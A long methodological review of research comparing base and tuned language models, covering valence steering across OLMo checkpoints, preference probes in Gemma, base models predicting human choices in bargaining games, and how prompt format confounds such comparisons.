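OLMo-2-32B also has public checkpoints from its base, SFT and DPO stages. The researchers took transcripts that the finished model had written and ran every checkpoint on them, with 80 sessions per checkpoint. They measured how steeply the log-odds rose with steering strength. The effect of the hidden state was small in the base model, somewhat larger after SFT, and close to its final size after DPO.

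The direction hardly changed. When Berg and Kaiser built it separately for each checkpoint, the cosine similarity between the base model's direction and the finished model's was 0.995, where 1 means identical directions. They conclude that DPO used a representation of valence that already existed after pretraining. Parikh's brand shares also rose most clearly at DPO, though that study compared visible options.

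### Why the base model may have ignored the zones

Like the effect of the hidden state, the effect of the words was small in the base model and much larger after DPO. This is surprising, because the words leave little doubt about which zone is better. In one transcript, Zone N1 is "downright terrifying", while Zone W6 is full of music and laughter. A model that can predict stories should expect the visitor to choose W6.

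The words therefore serve as a control, and the base model did poorly on it, probably because of the format. The base model read a conversation written by a tuned model, apparently with the chat-template markers, and then an instruction to reply with only the name of a zone. It may not have treated the last line as the visitor's decision. If so, the small effect of the hidden state doesn't show that valence and choice are unconnected in the base model, since even plain words had little measured effect with this prompt.

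As with the brand shares, DPO may have made the model's answers more extreme in general, without creating a new connection between valence and choice. Comparing the stages again on an unrelated question about the zones, such as which one was indoors, would show how much of the increase is specific to valence.

The direction's stability across checkpoints (0.995) is weaker evidence than it seems, because the checkpoints come from the same base model and probably have similar directions for many other contrasts. Any model that predicts stories well also has to distinguish cheerful passages from gloomy ones. The direction shows that the base model represents the mood of a text, but it doesn't show that the model has a state that is good or bad for the model itself.

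Even in the tuned models, the induced state did not clearly belong to the model. In another experiment, the text described visits by a person called Maya instead of the model's own visits. Steering during Maya's visits moved the model's own choice about as much as steering during its own visits had, with ratios of 0.99 to 1.08 in three models. Berg and Kaiser conclude that the state mainly becomes a property of the zone, which affects anyone who has to choose.

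### Predicting task choices from activations

A project on Gemma-3-27B used another method to look for preferences inside the model. In an early report, *Models have linear representations of what tasks they like*, the tuned model chose between pairs of tasks and completed the one it chose. The 10,000 tasks included mathematics problems, ordinary user requests and harmful requests. A Thurstonian model turned the choices into a utility for each task. The tuned model strongly preferred mathematics and fiction and avoided harmful requests.

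The next step was to predict these utilities with a linear probe, which is a weighted sum of the model's activations:

predicted utility = w · x + b

Here x is the list of activations from a middle layer after the model has read a single task, and training sets the weights w and the constant b. For tasks the probe had not seen, its predictions correlated with the measured utilities at 0.86. It correctly predicted which task in a pair was preferred 77% of the time.

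A probe could reach such figures just by recognising topics. If the model likes mathematics, a probe that recognises mathematics problems will predict well without finding anything like a preference. The report therefore also trained the probe on 11 of 12 topics and tested it on the remaining one. The correlation was still 0.82. It was 0.63 with activations from the base version of Gemma, and 0.35 with a small text-embedding model, which turns a text into numbers that represent its meaning. The three probes therefore explained about 67%, 40% and 12% of the variation in utility (the squares of the correlations).

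The base model made no choices in this experiment. The probe predicted the tuned model's choices from the base model's activations, so the 0.63 doesn't show that the base model shares those preferences or has any of its own. A probe could probably use a base model's activations to predict which films a particular critic likes, but that wouldn't mean the model shares the critic's taste.

The report itself raises this objection, suggesting that a base model may have complex features that only describe a task but happen to correlate with how much the tuned model likes it. For example, a feature that marks a request as harmful would help predict that the tuned model avoids it, even if the base model would complete it as readily as any other text. Later training could then turn such descriptions into evaluations. The other possibility in the report is that base models learn to represent the values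 of the character they are currently playing, and that tuned models reuse this representation for the assistant.

Two details make the comparison harder to interpret. The tuned model's probe used activations at the marker that opens the model's turn, while the base model's probe used activations at the last token of the task. The tuned model may have learned to gather information about the whole request at that marker, which would raise its correlation even if both models represented the task equally well. The text-embedding model was also small, and a better one might come closer to 0.63 from descriptions alone.

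The later paper, *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues, 2026), used a much larger embedding model as the baseline and reports that the probe on the tuned Gemma still predicted utilities better. It also reports tests that a purely descriptive feature should fail. When the tuned model acted as an ordinary assistant, the probe scored harmful conversations 4.52 lower than harmless ones on the same topics. When the prompt told the model to play an evil character, the probe scored the harmful ones 1.15 higher. A probe on the text embeddings showed no such reversal, although it was given the same prompts.

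The same direction also controlled choices. Gilg and colleagues added it to the activations for one task and subtracted it from those for the other. At the strongest setting, the tuned Gemma chose the task with the added direction about 99% of the time. When they reversed the signs, it chose that same task about 1% of the time. A random direction had no effect. The method had no similar effect in a larger Qwen model, so the result may not generalize to other models.

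The 0.63 result lacks these tests. A researcher could repeat them on the base model by placing the same task in the notebooks of two narrators, one who loves cheese and one who hates it, and checking whether the probe's score changes with the narrator. The researcher could then check whether steering makes the narrator more likely to pick one of two tasks. It would also help to measure the base model's own choices in a few-shot format and fit utilities to them. If the base model's activations predicted its own choices better than they predicted the tuned model's choices, they would contain more than a good description of the tasks.

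### Whether base models use what they represent

The OLMo and Gemma results fit the idea that a base model can distinguish pleasant situations from unpleasant ones and harmful tasks from harmless ones, but doesn't use these distinctions to choose. On this view, the model learns them in pretraining because it needs them to predict text, and later training connects them to its choices.

The GLM-4.5 Base results are evidence against the strongest version of this idea. If the model's trends did go upwards, its choices between A and B depended on how good the outcomes were, even with a prompt written for tuned models. Its task was easier in one respect, because the two outcomes appeared next to their letters, while OLMo's base model had to connect descriptions from twelve earlier turns with the name of a zone. The two models may therefore differ less than their results suggest.

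A base model may also use valence all the time, but to predict what its characters will do. To continue a story about a woman who had a terrible week in one town and a lovely week in another, the model has to predict where she will go next. If the prompt doesn't make clear that somebody is choosing, the model has no character's choice to predict, and its representation of the two towns may not affect the next token.

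A story version of the zone experiment could test this. The text would describe Maya's visits to both zones in plain prose and end with "Maya could spend one more day in either zone. She went back to Zone". A few short stories about other people and places could come first, with the pleasant place first in half of them and second in the other half. The researcher would change the words in some sessions and only the hidden state in others. Both the base and tuned models would run on the same text without a chat template.

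If the words strongly affected the base model and the hidden state had almost no effect, the base model could make the choice without using the induced state. That would support the view that later training creates the connection between the state and the choice. If both effects were strong, the connection would already exist after pretraining, and the increase at DPO would mostly reflect how well each checkpoint handles a chat.

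## Base models as predictors of human choices

If a base model represents good and bad outcomes to predict what characters do next, it should also be able to predict what real people choose. In 2026, researchers tested 120 pairs of base and tuned models on more than 10,000 decisions that people had made in games. The base model predicted better in 213 comparisons and the tuned model in 22. A base model's option probabilities can therefore depend on the situation in the prompt, but they are predictions of other people's choices.

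### A bargaining game

Three of the four families of games come from *GLEE* (Shapira, Madmon and colleagues, 2024), a collection of economic games in which players can send each other messages. In the bargaining game, Alice and Bob divide a sum of money. Alice proposes a split, and Bob accepts or rejects it. If he rejects it, he makes the next proposal. Each round of delay multiplies the value of a player's share by a fixed factor, and both get nothing if they never agree.

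Suppose the sum is $10,000, Bob's factor is 0.9 and Alice offers him 40%. Accepting gives Bob $4,000. If he rejects the offer and Alice then agrees to an even split, he gets 0.9 × $5,000, or $4,500, but she may refuse.

In the negotiation games, a buyer and a seller haggle over a price. In the persuasion games, a buyer decides whether to trust a seller's message about quality. The fourth family is repeated matrix games, in which two players choose moves at the same time in each of ten rounds. One of these is the prisoner's dilemma, where each player gains by betraying the other, but both do better if neither betrays than if both do.

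For each decision in the bargaining game, the researchers gave the model a prompt containing the exchange so far, which ended partway through a line of JSON (a notation for labelled data), just before the decision. They then took the probabilities the model assigned to "accept" and "reject" and rescaled them to add up to 1.

They dropped a pair from a family of games if either model's average menu mass was below 0.8.

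### Scoring by correlation

To score a model, the researchers computed the correlation between its probabilities of "accept", pᵢ, and the people's decisions, aᵢ, where 1 means accept and 0 means reject:

r = Σᵢ (pᵢ − p̄)(aᵢ − ā) / √( Σᵢ (pᵢ − p̄)² × Σᵢ (aᵢ − ā)² )

Here p̄ and ā are the averages. The correlation is high if the model gives "accept" a higher probability when people accepted than when they refused, even if its probabilities are all too high. Accuracy can rank models differently, as this invented example shows.

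| Offer to Bob | Bob's decision | Model 1, P(accept) | Model 2, P(accept) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | Reject | 55% | 10% |
| 35% | Reject | 60% | 90% |
| 45% | Accept | 70% | 80% |
| 50% | Accept | 75% | 85% |
| **Correlation** | | 0.95 | 0.50 |
| **Accuracy** | | 50% | 75% |

Model 1 puts the four offers in the right order but always considers acceptance more likely than refusal, so it gets both refusals wrong.

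### Results by game

The model with the higher correlation won the comparison. The main results leave out pairs in which neither model reached 0.3.

| Game | Base model won | Tuned model won | Base to tuned, all 120 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bargaining | 75 | 4 | 100 to 20 |
| Negotiation | 25 | 1 | 94 to 26 |
| Persuasion | 32 | 4 | 87 to 33 |
| Repeated matrix games | 81 | 13 | 99 to 21 |
| Total | 213 | 22 | 380 to 100 |

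The ratio of nearly ten to one depends on the exclusions, since it is just under four to one without them. The pairs are also not independent, because 32 of the 120 are pairs of Qwen models and some pairs share a base model.

In bargaining, the predictions of the base version of Llama-3.1-8B had a correlation of 0.45 with people's decisions, about as high as any model reached. They therefore explained only about 20% of the variation in those decisions. The tuned version's predictions had a correlation of −0.03.

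Tuned models predicted human choices better in the first round of a game. They won 61 to 32 in bargaining, but their smaller leads in negotiation and persuasion could be due to chance. From the second round on, base models won 82 to 4 in bargaining, 56 to 1 in negotiation and 31 to 8 in persuasion.

A finding in *GLEE* may help explain the change. Alice's first offer correlated at 0.63 with her final payoff when a person played Bob against a language model, but at only 0.18 when a language model played Bob against a person. People's later decisions seem to depend on how the bargaining began, and tuned models may underestimate this.

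Tuned models also won 62 to 28 on choices between lotteries and 57 to 14 on matrix games played only once. The researchers conclude that tuning moves models towards what people ought to choose by the standards of game theory or good conduct. This improves predictions when people follow those standards and worsens them when people bluff, retaliate or return favours.

The individual results support this explanation less well than the totals do. In all five Qwen pairs with at least 32 billion parameters, the base model predicted the lottery choices better than the tuned one. The largest gains from tuning often came where the base model had done badly, as with Llama-3.1-8B, whose correlation rose from 0.19 to 0.67. Tuning may have helped such models understand the question. For the matrix games played once, every model's correlation in the paper's table is between −0.13 and 0.16, which is hard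 to reconcile with a clear advantage for the tuned models.

### Fourteen versions of the prompt

The researchers tested the original prompt and 13 variants. The original and nine of the variants left enough valid pairs to compare, and base models kept their advantage in all ten. Some of these variants told the model to predict what a participant had decided. Others described the player as selfish, fair-minded, inexperienced or guided by gut feeling. One swapped the order of accepting and rejecting in the prompt.

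The other four variants left too few valid pairs. Three replaced the JSON ending with "The decision is:", "Answer:" or "I", and the fourth removed the dialogue. With "Answer:" or "I", the total probability of the menu options fell from about 90% to below 10%. The base models' advantage therefore holds only for prompts that make anything except a decision an unlikely continuation.

### Content and position bias

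A constant bias can't produce these correlations. If a model always favours "accept" by the same amount, or always favours the first option in the prompt, its probabilities don't rise and fall with people's decisions. A clearly positive correlation means something in the individual situation changed the model's answer. Base models showed little sign of this in the lettered surveys.

A base model can predict people's choices well without using the offer. If people accept more readily in later rounds, a model that raises the probability of "accept" every round will score well even if it never compares the amounts. The base models' lead appeared only after the first round, so it probably comes from how they use the history. A researcher could check whether they also use the offer by changing Bob's share from 50% to 10% and keeping the rest of the prompt the same.

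### Predicting a chooser and having a preference

A base model's own preference should show up as a tendency that remains across many different choosers. A correct prediction that Bob will reject an offer of 20% of the money is not evidence that the model dislikes unequal splits, because the same model may predict that another chooser, who has been accepting low offers from other partners, will take the 20%.

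Base models' survey answers change with the person described. In *Emulate or Estimate?*, Grief-Albert, Bo and colleagues (2026) had three base models and their tuned versions answer 59 questions about the economy as members of groups such as Democrats, Republicans and Protestants. The base models wrote their answers in an interview, without seeing any options, and another language model sorted the answers into the survey's categories. Groups that differed more in real life also tended to differ more in the base models' answers, with rank correlations of 0.61 to 0.75. The differences between groups were about 70% of their real size in the base models and about twice their real size in the tuned models.

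The same base model therefore gives a Democrat's answers in one interview and a Republican's in another. *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation* (2026) describes base models as mixtures of many human authors, whereas later training is designed to create a single voice. This is the same problem as with the unnamed narrator, except that the prompt now identifies who is choosing.

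A person's earlier responses seem to help a model predict their choices more than a description of the person does. *Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2026) tested models on records of hundreds of psychology experiments with about 208,000 participants. Each prompt contained one participant's session so far, and the score was based on the probability the model assigned to that person's actual responses. Base models predicted the responses better than tuned models in almost every comparison, although the average difference was small. Adding the participant's age, nationality and other details made almost no difference.

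A base model could still have a leaning of its own on top of these predictions. If it gave "accept" an average probability of 70% when people accepted half the offers, the extra 20 points might reflect a preference or just how common the word is. Correlation with people's choices can't detect this leaning, because adding 20 points to every probability leaves the correlation unchanged.

### Why the Swiss questionnaire gave the opposite result

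Haller and colleagues found that tuned models predicted politicians' answers to the Swiss questionnaire better than base models did. Two of the base models they tested, along with their tuned versions, were also in the 120-pair study.

| Model | Test | Base | Tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Questionnaire, accuracy | 48.8% | 64.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Bargaining, correlation | 0.45 | −0.03 |
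| Llama 3.1 70B | Questionnaire, accuracy | 54.5% | 83.9% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | Bargaining, correlation | 0.39 | −0.27 |

Model size can't explain the difference, since the same models gave opposite results. The base models' lead in bargaining was larger among larger models, and the tuned version's lead on the questionnaire was larger at 70B than at 8B.

The choice of score explains little of this difference. The base models leaned towards "yes", which can lower accuracy without lowering a correlation. But on the statements about state security and punishing criminals, the 70B base model predicted the wrong answer for most politicians, so its yes-or-no predictions were negatively correlated with the answers. The tuned model predicted most of them correctly, so it would score higher on these statements under either measure. Binz and colleagues also found that base models did better on both probability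 and accuracy.

A longer history doesn't always favour base models either. They took the lead in the games once there was some history, but did worse on the questionnaire after 60 answers. The kind of history may matter more than its length. In a repeated matrix game, the earlier moves are answers to the same choice, so continuing a player's pattern is often a good prediction. On the questionnaire, the earlier answers are to other questions, and copying them may have misled the base models. Continuing a pattern doesn't explain the bargaining results as easily, because an acceptance ends the game and so all of Bob's earlier decisions in it are rejections.

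The distinction between saying yes or no and making a move doesn't explain the results either. "Accept" and "reject" are close to "yes" and "no", and choosing a lottery is a move, but tuned models won more of the lottery comparisons. Base models can also do well on surveys. In the interviews by Grief-Albert and colleagues, base models' answers were closer to the real distribution than tuned models' answers for every group, though tuned models were generally better when asked to estimate the percentages directly.

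Another possible reason is how much people disagree. *SimBench* (Hu, Baumann and colleagues, 2025) compared 13 pairs of base and tuned models on predicting how groups of people answer. Tuning helped on questions where most people agreed and hurt where opinion was most divided. The politicians were almost evenly divided on most of the seven statements, which would seem to favour the base models, but their 60 earlier answers left little uncertainty about how each would respond, since the largest tuned model predicted 88.8% of the responses correctly. Tuning may help when the prompt leaves little doubt about the answer and hurt when people in the same situation still choose differently. The evidence is indirect, because Hu and colleagues read the probabilities of the answer letters from the base models but had the tuned models write out percentages.

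Prompt format could also explain much of the difference. The questionnaire gave base models chat-template markers and an instruction before every question, whereas the games gave them a line to complete. Binz and colleagues used no chat template in their main comparison, and base models did better there. The tuned models' predictions became worse when given the template. A researcher would have to rerun the Swiss questionnaire as plain questions and answers to measure how much the markers worsened the base models' results.

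## How prompt format confounds comparisons of base and tuned models

Llama 3.1's base models predicted people's responses less accurately than their tuned versions did on the Swiss questionnaire but more accurately in the bargaining games. The prompts may explain part of this reversal. Researchers who compare base and tuned models to learn how training changed a model's choices usually change the prompt as well as the weights, so a difference in the answers may come from either.

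### What changes along with the weights

The table shows typical setups. A system prompt is a text placed before the conversation that tells a model how to behave.

| Part of the setup | Base model | Tuned model |
|---|---|---|
| Markers | Plain text | Chat template |
| System prompt | None | Often a default one, such as "You are a helpful assistant" |
| Worked examples | Several answered questions | None |
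| Start of the reply | An opening such as "Answer:" | None |
| Reading the choice | Probabilities of the options | Written text |
| Discarded replies | Continuations without a choice | Refusals |

Any of these can change the result even if the weights stay the same. In the brand study, for example, one tuned model's scored choices after "I'd pick" differed from those in its written replies.

The wording often changes too. *Narrowing the Horizon* (2026) studies which topics models bring up when they describe something. The base models continued a first-person opening that ended with "I would write the following:", while the tuned models were instructed to describe the same thing in a sentence. If the base models' descriptions were more personal, the word "I" in their prompt might be the reason.

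Researchers can remove some of these differences. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) examines how a stated opinion sways a model's answer. The usual prompt for tuned models contains the words "I believe the answer is", but in plain text "I" doesn't clearly refer to a user. The researchers gave the base model "The answer is" followed by an option, then tested the tuned model with the same wording. The tuned model still had its chat template, so the prompts still differed in their markers.

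Discarded replies are easy to overlook because they often don't appear in the final percentages. Suppose a base model gives 30 replies for tea, 30 for coffee and 40 that make no choice. Its tuned version gives 12 for tea, 8 for coffee and 80 refusals. Among the usable replies, tea's share rises from 50% to 60%, although the tuned model chooses tea less than half as often. A study should report the number of unusable replies for each model and, if possible, the reasons.

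### Identical prompts and natural prompts

The same prompt will usually be less familiar to one model than to the other, so giving it to both may not make the comparison fairer. *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (2026) reports that Qwen3-1.7B-Base produced gibberish when given chat-formatted prompts. The researchers then switched to plain text for the base model and kept the chat format for the tuned one. The rate of the word "philosophy" in responses to introspective questions was below 9% for the base model and 34% for the tuned one. The researchers acknowledge that this comparison mixes the effect of training with the handling of the chat template, and they suggest a few-shot prompt for the base model as a cleaner test.

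Using plain text for both models can instead put the tuned model at a disadvantage. *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning* (2026) tested 41 models on stories about characters with mistaken beliefs, using the same unfinished passages for all of them. The researchers worried about this disadvantage, so they tested the 21 tuned models again with questions in their own chat templates. The second test suits the tuned models better, but it changes both the markers and the wording.

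Researchers therefore have to choose between giving both models the same prompt, which may handicap one of them, and giving each model a prompt that suits it, which makes the prompts differ. Sometimes this choice changes the size of the difference between the models but not its direction. *Pairwise Reference Alignment as a Model-Level Ordinal Observable* (2026) compares models' rankings with a reference ranking. At every size of Qwen2.5, the tuned model agreed with the reference more than the base model did, in both plain text and chat format. At 3 and 7 billion parameters, the tuned model's lead over the base model was much larger in chat format.

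### Two models in two formats

The most informative design tests both models in both formats. Here are invented probabilities of choosing option X.

| | Plain text | Chat format |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.55 | 0.50 |
| Tuned model | 0.60 | 0.80 |

The difference between the two models is 25 percentage points (0.80 − 0.55) with natural prompts, 5 points if both get plain text, and 30 points if both get the chat format.

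There are two ways to divide the 25 points between weights and format. Changing the weights first, while keeping plain text, adds 5 points, and changing the format then adds 20:

0.80 − 0.55 = (0.60 − 0.55) + (0.80 − 0.60)

Changing the format first, while keeping the base model, subtracts 5 points, and changing the weights then adds 30:

0.80 − 0.55 = (0.50 − 0.55) + (0.80 − 0.50)

Training accounts for a fifth of the difference in the first calculation and for more than all of it in the second. Both calculations are correct, and nothing in the data favors either order. Averaging the two results attributes 17.5 points to training and 7.5 to the format, but this is only a convention for treating the two orders equally.

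The calculations disagree because the format affects the two models differently:

interaction = (0.80 − 0.60) − (0.50 − 0.55) = 0.25

The chat format raises the probability of X by 20 points in the tuned model and lowers it by 5 in the base model. If it had the same effect on both models, the interaction would be 0 and the two calculations would agree.

The markers affect the tuned model largely because training taught it how to respond after them, so subtracting the effect of the format would also remove part of what training did. It is better to report all four numbers and choose the comparison that fits the question. A company that wants to know what users will see needs the 0.80, while the 5-point difference is useful to a researcher studying whether training changed how the model continues ordinary text.

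The interaction also depends on the scale. If the chat format moves one model from 50% to 70% and another from 80% to 90%, its effect in percentage points is twice as large for the first model. In log-odds, the effects are nearly equal, at 0.85 and 0.81.

*Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) ran every checkpoint in both prompt formats. It measures how firm a model's answers are by their lead in logits. Among other comparisons, it compares the base Llama 3.1 70B with the tuned 8B model.

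| | Plain text | Chat format |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B, base | 3.5 | 2.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, tuned | 5.0 | 5.9 |

The tuned model is firmer in every comparison, but the difference is 1.5 in plain text, 2.4 with natural prompts and 3.8 in chat format. The models also differ in size, although size had little effect on firmness among the base models.

The effect of format varied between model families. The tuned versions of Llama 3.1, Tulu 3 and OLMo 2 were about as firm in plain text as in chat, so the researchers concluded that their extra firmness was in the weights. The chat format raised the lead from roughly 7–10 to 11–12 in Qwen2.5 and from 5–8 to 14–16 in Mistral. A format correction estimated from one family would therefore be wrong for another.

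Using plain labels such as "User:" and "Assistant:" as a compromise between the two formats can also affect the answer. With these labels, OLMo 2's base model still deferred more to a professor than to an anonymous suggestion, but its ranking of the user and the professor reversed. The labels make the text read as an assistant's reply, and an assistant may treat a user differently than an unnamed writer would.

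### Scored letters and written answers

Even an identical prompt and scoring rule can measure different things in base and tuned models. In *My Answer is C*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024) compared the most probable first letter with the written answer in six tuned models. They used 414 opinion questions, each with the options in ten different orders, and trained a classifier to identify the choice in each written answer.

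The two methods disagreed 66.2% of the time for the chat version of Llama 2 7B and 13.3% of the time for the 70B version. Refusals explain part of the disagreement, since the 7B model refused to answer about half the questions. Tuned models may also begin with a word such as "Sure" before they choose.

Suppose a tuned model gives "Sure" a probability of 0.90 as the first token, A 0.06 and B 0.02. Letter scoring compares only A and B, so it gives A a share of 75%. But if the model always chooses B after "Sure", its written answer will usually be B. The menu mass, which is the total probability of A and B, is only 0.08, so the researcher could see that this model is unlikely to begin with a letter.

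Telling the models to start with a letter reduced the disagreement between letter scores and written answers in five of the six models. Disagreement was usually higher with a format example than with that instruction. The example, taken from the 2023 study by Santurkar and colleagues, used placeholder options and marked C as the answer. C was the 70B model's most probable letter about 85% of the time with the example, compared with 32% with the instruction. The written answers were spread more evenly. A format example can therefore bias letter scores much more than written answers.

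In five of the six models, the written answers also changed less than the first-token answers when the options were reordered. *Look at the Text* (2024), a follow-up, likewise found written answers more robust when they disagreed with the first token. Some of this stability may come from refusals, because a model that refuses under every ordering counts as perfectly consistent.

Neither study shows how well letter scores match a base model's written text, which is a serious gap when comparing base and tuned models. If letter scores predict what the base model writes but not what the tuned model writes, part of the difference between their scores will come from the scoring method. Using letters for the base model and written answers for the tuned one doesn't solve the problem, because the models then differ in how they are scored as well as in their weights. Where possible, a study should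 use both methods on both models.

### Three comparisons from 2026

Three recent studies show how much the conclusion depends on the setup. *As a Language Model* (Maczan, 2026) examines how models describe themselves. *Probing the Structure and Dynamics of LLM Value Expression through Value Conflicts* (Zhang, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) compares the values in replies from Qwen2.5-32B and its tuned version. *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference* (Spangher, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models' judgments of texts predict which texts people prefer.

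| Study | Prompts | Scoring | Main difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maczan | Plain text for the base models, both formats for the tuned ones | Another model labels written text | Tuned models disclaim feelings more often |
| Zhang and colleagues | The same instructions for both models | GPT-4o scores written text | Some values shift in opposite directions |
| Spangher and colleagues | The same instructions, then instructions adapted to each model | Written scores or first-token probabilities | Tuned models usually predict people's preferences better |

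Maczan prompted eight pairs of models, with up to 9 billion parameters, to talk about themselves, for example by asking what it felt like to be them. Claude Opus 4.8 checked each reply for a disclaimer, such as "I'm just a language model", and for claims of experience, such as "I feel".

| | Base, plain text | Tuned, plain text | Tuned, chat format |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclaimers | 12% | 36% | 53% |
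| Claims of experience | 5.5% | 15% | 1% |

The prompt format can change the direction of a result. In plain text, the tuned models claimed experience 9.5 points more often than the base models, but with natural prompts they claimed it 4.5 points less often. A researcher who ran only one of these comparisons would conclude that training either increased or suppressed such claims, depending on the format.

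Disclaimers increase in both comparisons. With natural prompts, they rise by 24 points when tuned weights replace base weights in plain text, and by another 17 when the tuned models get their chat templates, for a total of 41. Maczan did not run the base models in the chat format, so the increase cannot be divided the other way, by changing the format first and the weights second.

The result is relevant to preferences because a tuned model asked for its favourite animal may produce a disclaimer in chat but name an animal in plain text. Researchers who count only replies that name an animal will miss this effect of the format.

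Zhang and colleagues used the same procedure for both models, but the prompts suit a tuned model. A typical prompt describes a dilemma and asks, "what do you think they should do and why?" A base model may answer, or it may continue with another dilemma, and GPT-4o scores the output either way.

In one test, the prompt reported criticism of a value and asked the model to discuss the value's downsides. GPT-4o then rated the reply's attitude to the value from −2 to +2. The average for power was −0.67 in the base model and −1.35 in the tuned model. For universalism, or concern for all people and nature, it was +0.15 in the base model and +0.58 in the tuned model. Base replies that wandered off the subject could explain much of the difference, because a text with no stance scores 0. If half of the tuned model's replies also wandered off the subject, its averages would be about −0.68 for power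 and +0.29 for universalism. The first would match the base model's average, but the second would still be higher, so off-topic replies may not explain the whole difference.

In another test, the prompt described an emergency and required an immediate choice between options A and B, each of which put one value above another. The table shows how much each value's relative priority changed from the ordinary dilemmas, which had no lettered options.

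| Value | Place in the study's value pairs | Base model | Tuned model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power | First | +2.97 | +0.77 |
| Stimulation | First | +0.39 | −0.49 |
| Hedonism | First | +0.30 | −0.96 |
| Universalism | Second | −1.87 | +0.07 |
| Conformity | Second | −1.34 | +0.40 |

In the base model, all three values that come first in their pairs rose, and both values that come second fell. If the prompts kept this order, a model that usually chose option A would produce the same pattern. The change of direction in four of the five values might then mean that training reduced position bias, not that it changed the model's values. Swapping the options would test this. Zhang and colleagues call the comparison exploratory and don't draw a causal conclusion from a single pair of models.

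Value scores of this kind have another problem when a refusal counts as expressing a value. If a user asks for a copy of a whole textbook, a refusal may score as respect for intellectual property. A base model that treats the request as ordinary text to continue would score low, even if it had no preference about copyright. A rise in the score after SFT might show only that the model had learned to refuse requests.

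Spangher and colleagues had base models score texts on 24 criteria, then used the scores to predict which papers a conference accepted, which public comments received a government response and which stories readers upvoted. To check that the models could do the scoring at all, they mixed 30 real texts with 30 made of shuffled words. A model passed if it scored a real text higher than a scrambled one at least 80% of the time.

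The table shows the results for Gemma-3-12B, using first-token probabilities. A model that guessed would get about 50% in every column.

| Task | Check, base | Check, tuned | Prediction, base | Prediction, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Papers | 75% | 99.9% | 55.9% | 66.3% |
| Comments | 47% | 81% | 60.2% | 65.0% |
| Stories | 63% | 100% | 56.4% | 64.2% |

The tuned model predicted people's preferences better in all three tasks. But the base model failed the check every time, so its poor predictions don't show that it knew less about good papers or stories. Training had at least taught the tuned model to act as a judge, and it may also have added knowledge of what people prefer. The researchers could not separate the two effects and wrote, "We do not read the differences as post-training effects."

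The scoring method also changed the gap between the tuned and base models. On the comments, the tuned version of Llama-3.1-8B did better than the base version by 13.2 points with written scores and by 7.3 points with first-token probabilities. The base model wrote only 0 or 10, so its written scores carried little information.

The researchers then tried to find the best instructions for each model by having another language model rewrite them over three rounds without seeing the human preferences. The tuned Gemma still led its base model by 10, 6 and 7 points on papers, comments and stories, while the tuned Llama's leads were 6, 5 and 0 points. Adapting the prompts is a reasonable way to treat both models fairly, but it can't help much if no instruction makes the base model perform the task. When a base model gave every text a similar score, most of the rewrites did not get it to separate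 the texts.

In a preference study, control questions such as the one about finding or losing a wallet could serve the same purpose.

### Several formats and their spread

*Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive* (2026) compared 120 pairs of base and tuned models in bargaining and other games, and included both kinds of model in both plain text and chat format. Its main results come from natural prompts. It ran base models in chat format to check whether the template alone could give them any advantage the tuned models had, and tuned models in plain text to see how they performed without their usual format.

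Four combinations are still a small sample of possible prompts. Suppose a tuned model's preference for X is 5, 12 and 18 points higher than its base version's in three formats, and 3 points lower in a fourth. The average difference is 8 points, but the standard deviation across formats is 9. If we treat the four as a random sample of formats, a 95% interval for the average runs from about −6 to 22. Thousands of samples in one format could give a much narrower interval, but only for that format.

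Hung (2026), in *How much of a measured AI preference is the model*, measured how much question format matters by asking eight tuned models about 15 outcomes, such as shutdown and repetitive work, using five kinds of question. Some questions made the models choose between two outcomes, for example, and others asked for an exchange rate between them. The variance calculation uses only the five models with complete data.

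Some of the differences between models in how they ranked the outcomes stayed the same across the kinds of question (variance V₁ = 0.0279). Others depended on the kind of question (V₂ = 0.1963). The share that depended on the question was therefore

V₂ / (V₁ + V₂) = 0.1963 / 0.2242 = 87.6%

In simulated data where all five question types measured the same preferences, this share averaged 27.8%, so imprecise measurement can't explain most of it.

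The reliability of a model's ranking also depends on the random variance between repeats, V₃ = 0.3279. With k kinds of question and r repeats of each, it is

reliability = V₁ / (V₁ + V₂/k + V₃/(kr))

Five kinds of question with five repeats give a reliability of 0.35. Doubling the repeats raises this only to 0.38, while doubling the kinds of question raises it to 0.52. Reaching 0.80 would take about 38 kinds of question. Some outcomes were much easier to measure than others, and answers about human oversight reached 0.89 with the original design.

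Hung's study included no base models, and its kinds of question differ from each other more than a plain and a chat version of the same question do. Its exact numbers therefore don't apply to a comparison of base and tuned models. But the formula shows why adding formats helps more than adding repeats, since more repeats reduce only V₃.

### Training only the format

Another remedy is to train the base model briefly to answer in the required form. Liu and colleagues trained on opinion questions, which also taught the models opinions. A more neutral training set could consist of questions about which of two numbers is larger, with the correct answer appearing equally often in each position.

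The researcher could measure the preference after 50, 100 and 200 training examples. If the menu mass rises while tea's share stays near 60%, the training has probably made an existing preference easier to measure. If tea's share rises from 50% to 70%, the training may have uncovered a preference that position bias had hidden, or it may have created one. Repeating the procedure with a different neutral subject, such as spelling, would help show whether the change depends on the training questions.

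The tuned model should receive the same extra training, so that both models have been trained on the format. Even then, the results are for a slightly altered base model. A few-shot prompt avoids changing the weights, but its examples can also influence the answer.

### Two tuned models built on one base

Researchers can avoid prompting the base model by comparing two models tuned from it. If later training determines the preferences, the two may differ even though they started from the same weights. Hung compared Meta's tuned version of Llama 3.1 70B with Hermes 3, which Nous Research made from the same base.

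Their preferences over the 15 outcomes correlated at only 0.05. Llama's preferences correlated much more strongly with those of DeepSeek (0.60), GLM (0.58) and GPT (0.57), which don't share its weights. Taken at face value, this suggests that later training matters far more than the shared base.

However, only 37.1% of Hermes' replies were usable. More than half were malformed, and a third of all its replies ran into the length limit. Its preferences also correlated weakly with every other model's, with a maximum of 0.26. Random error lowers a correlation according to

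measured correlation = true correlation × √(R₁R₂)

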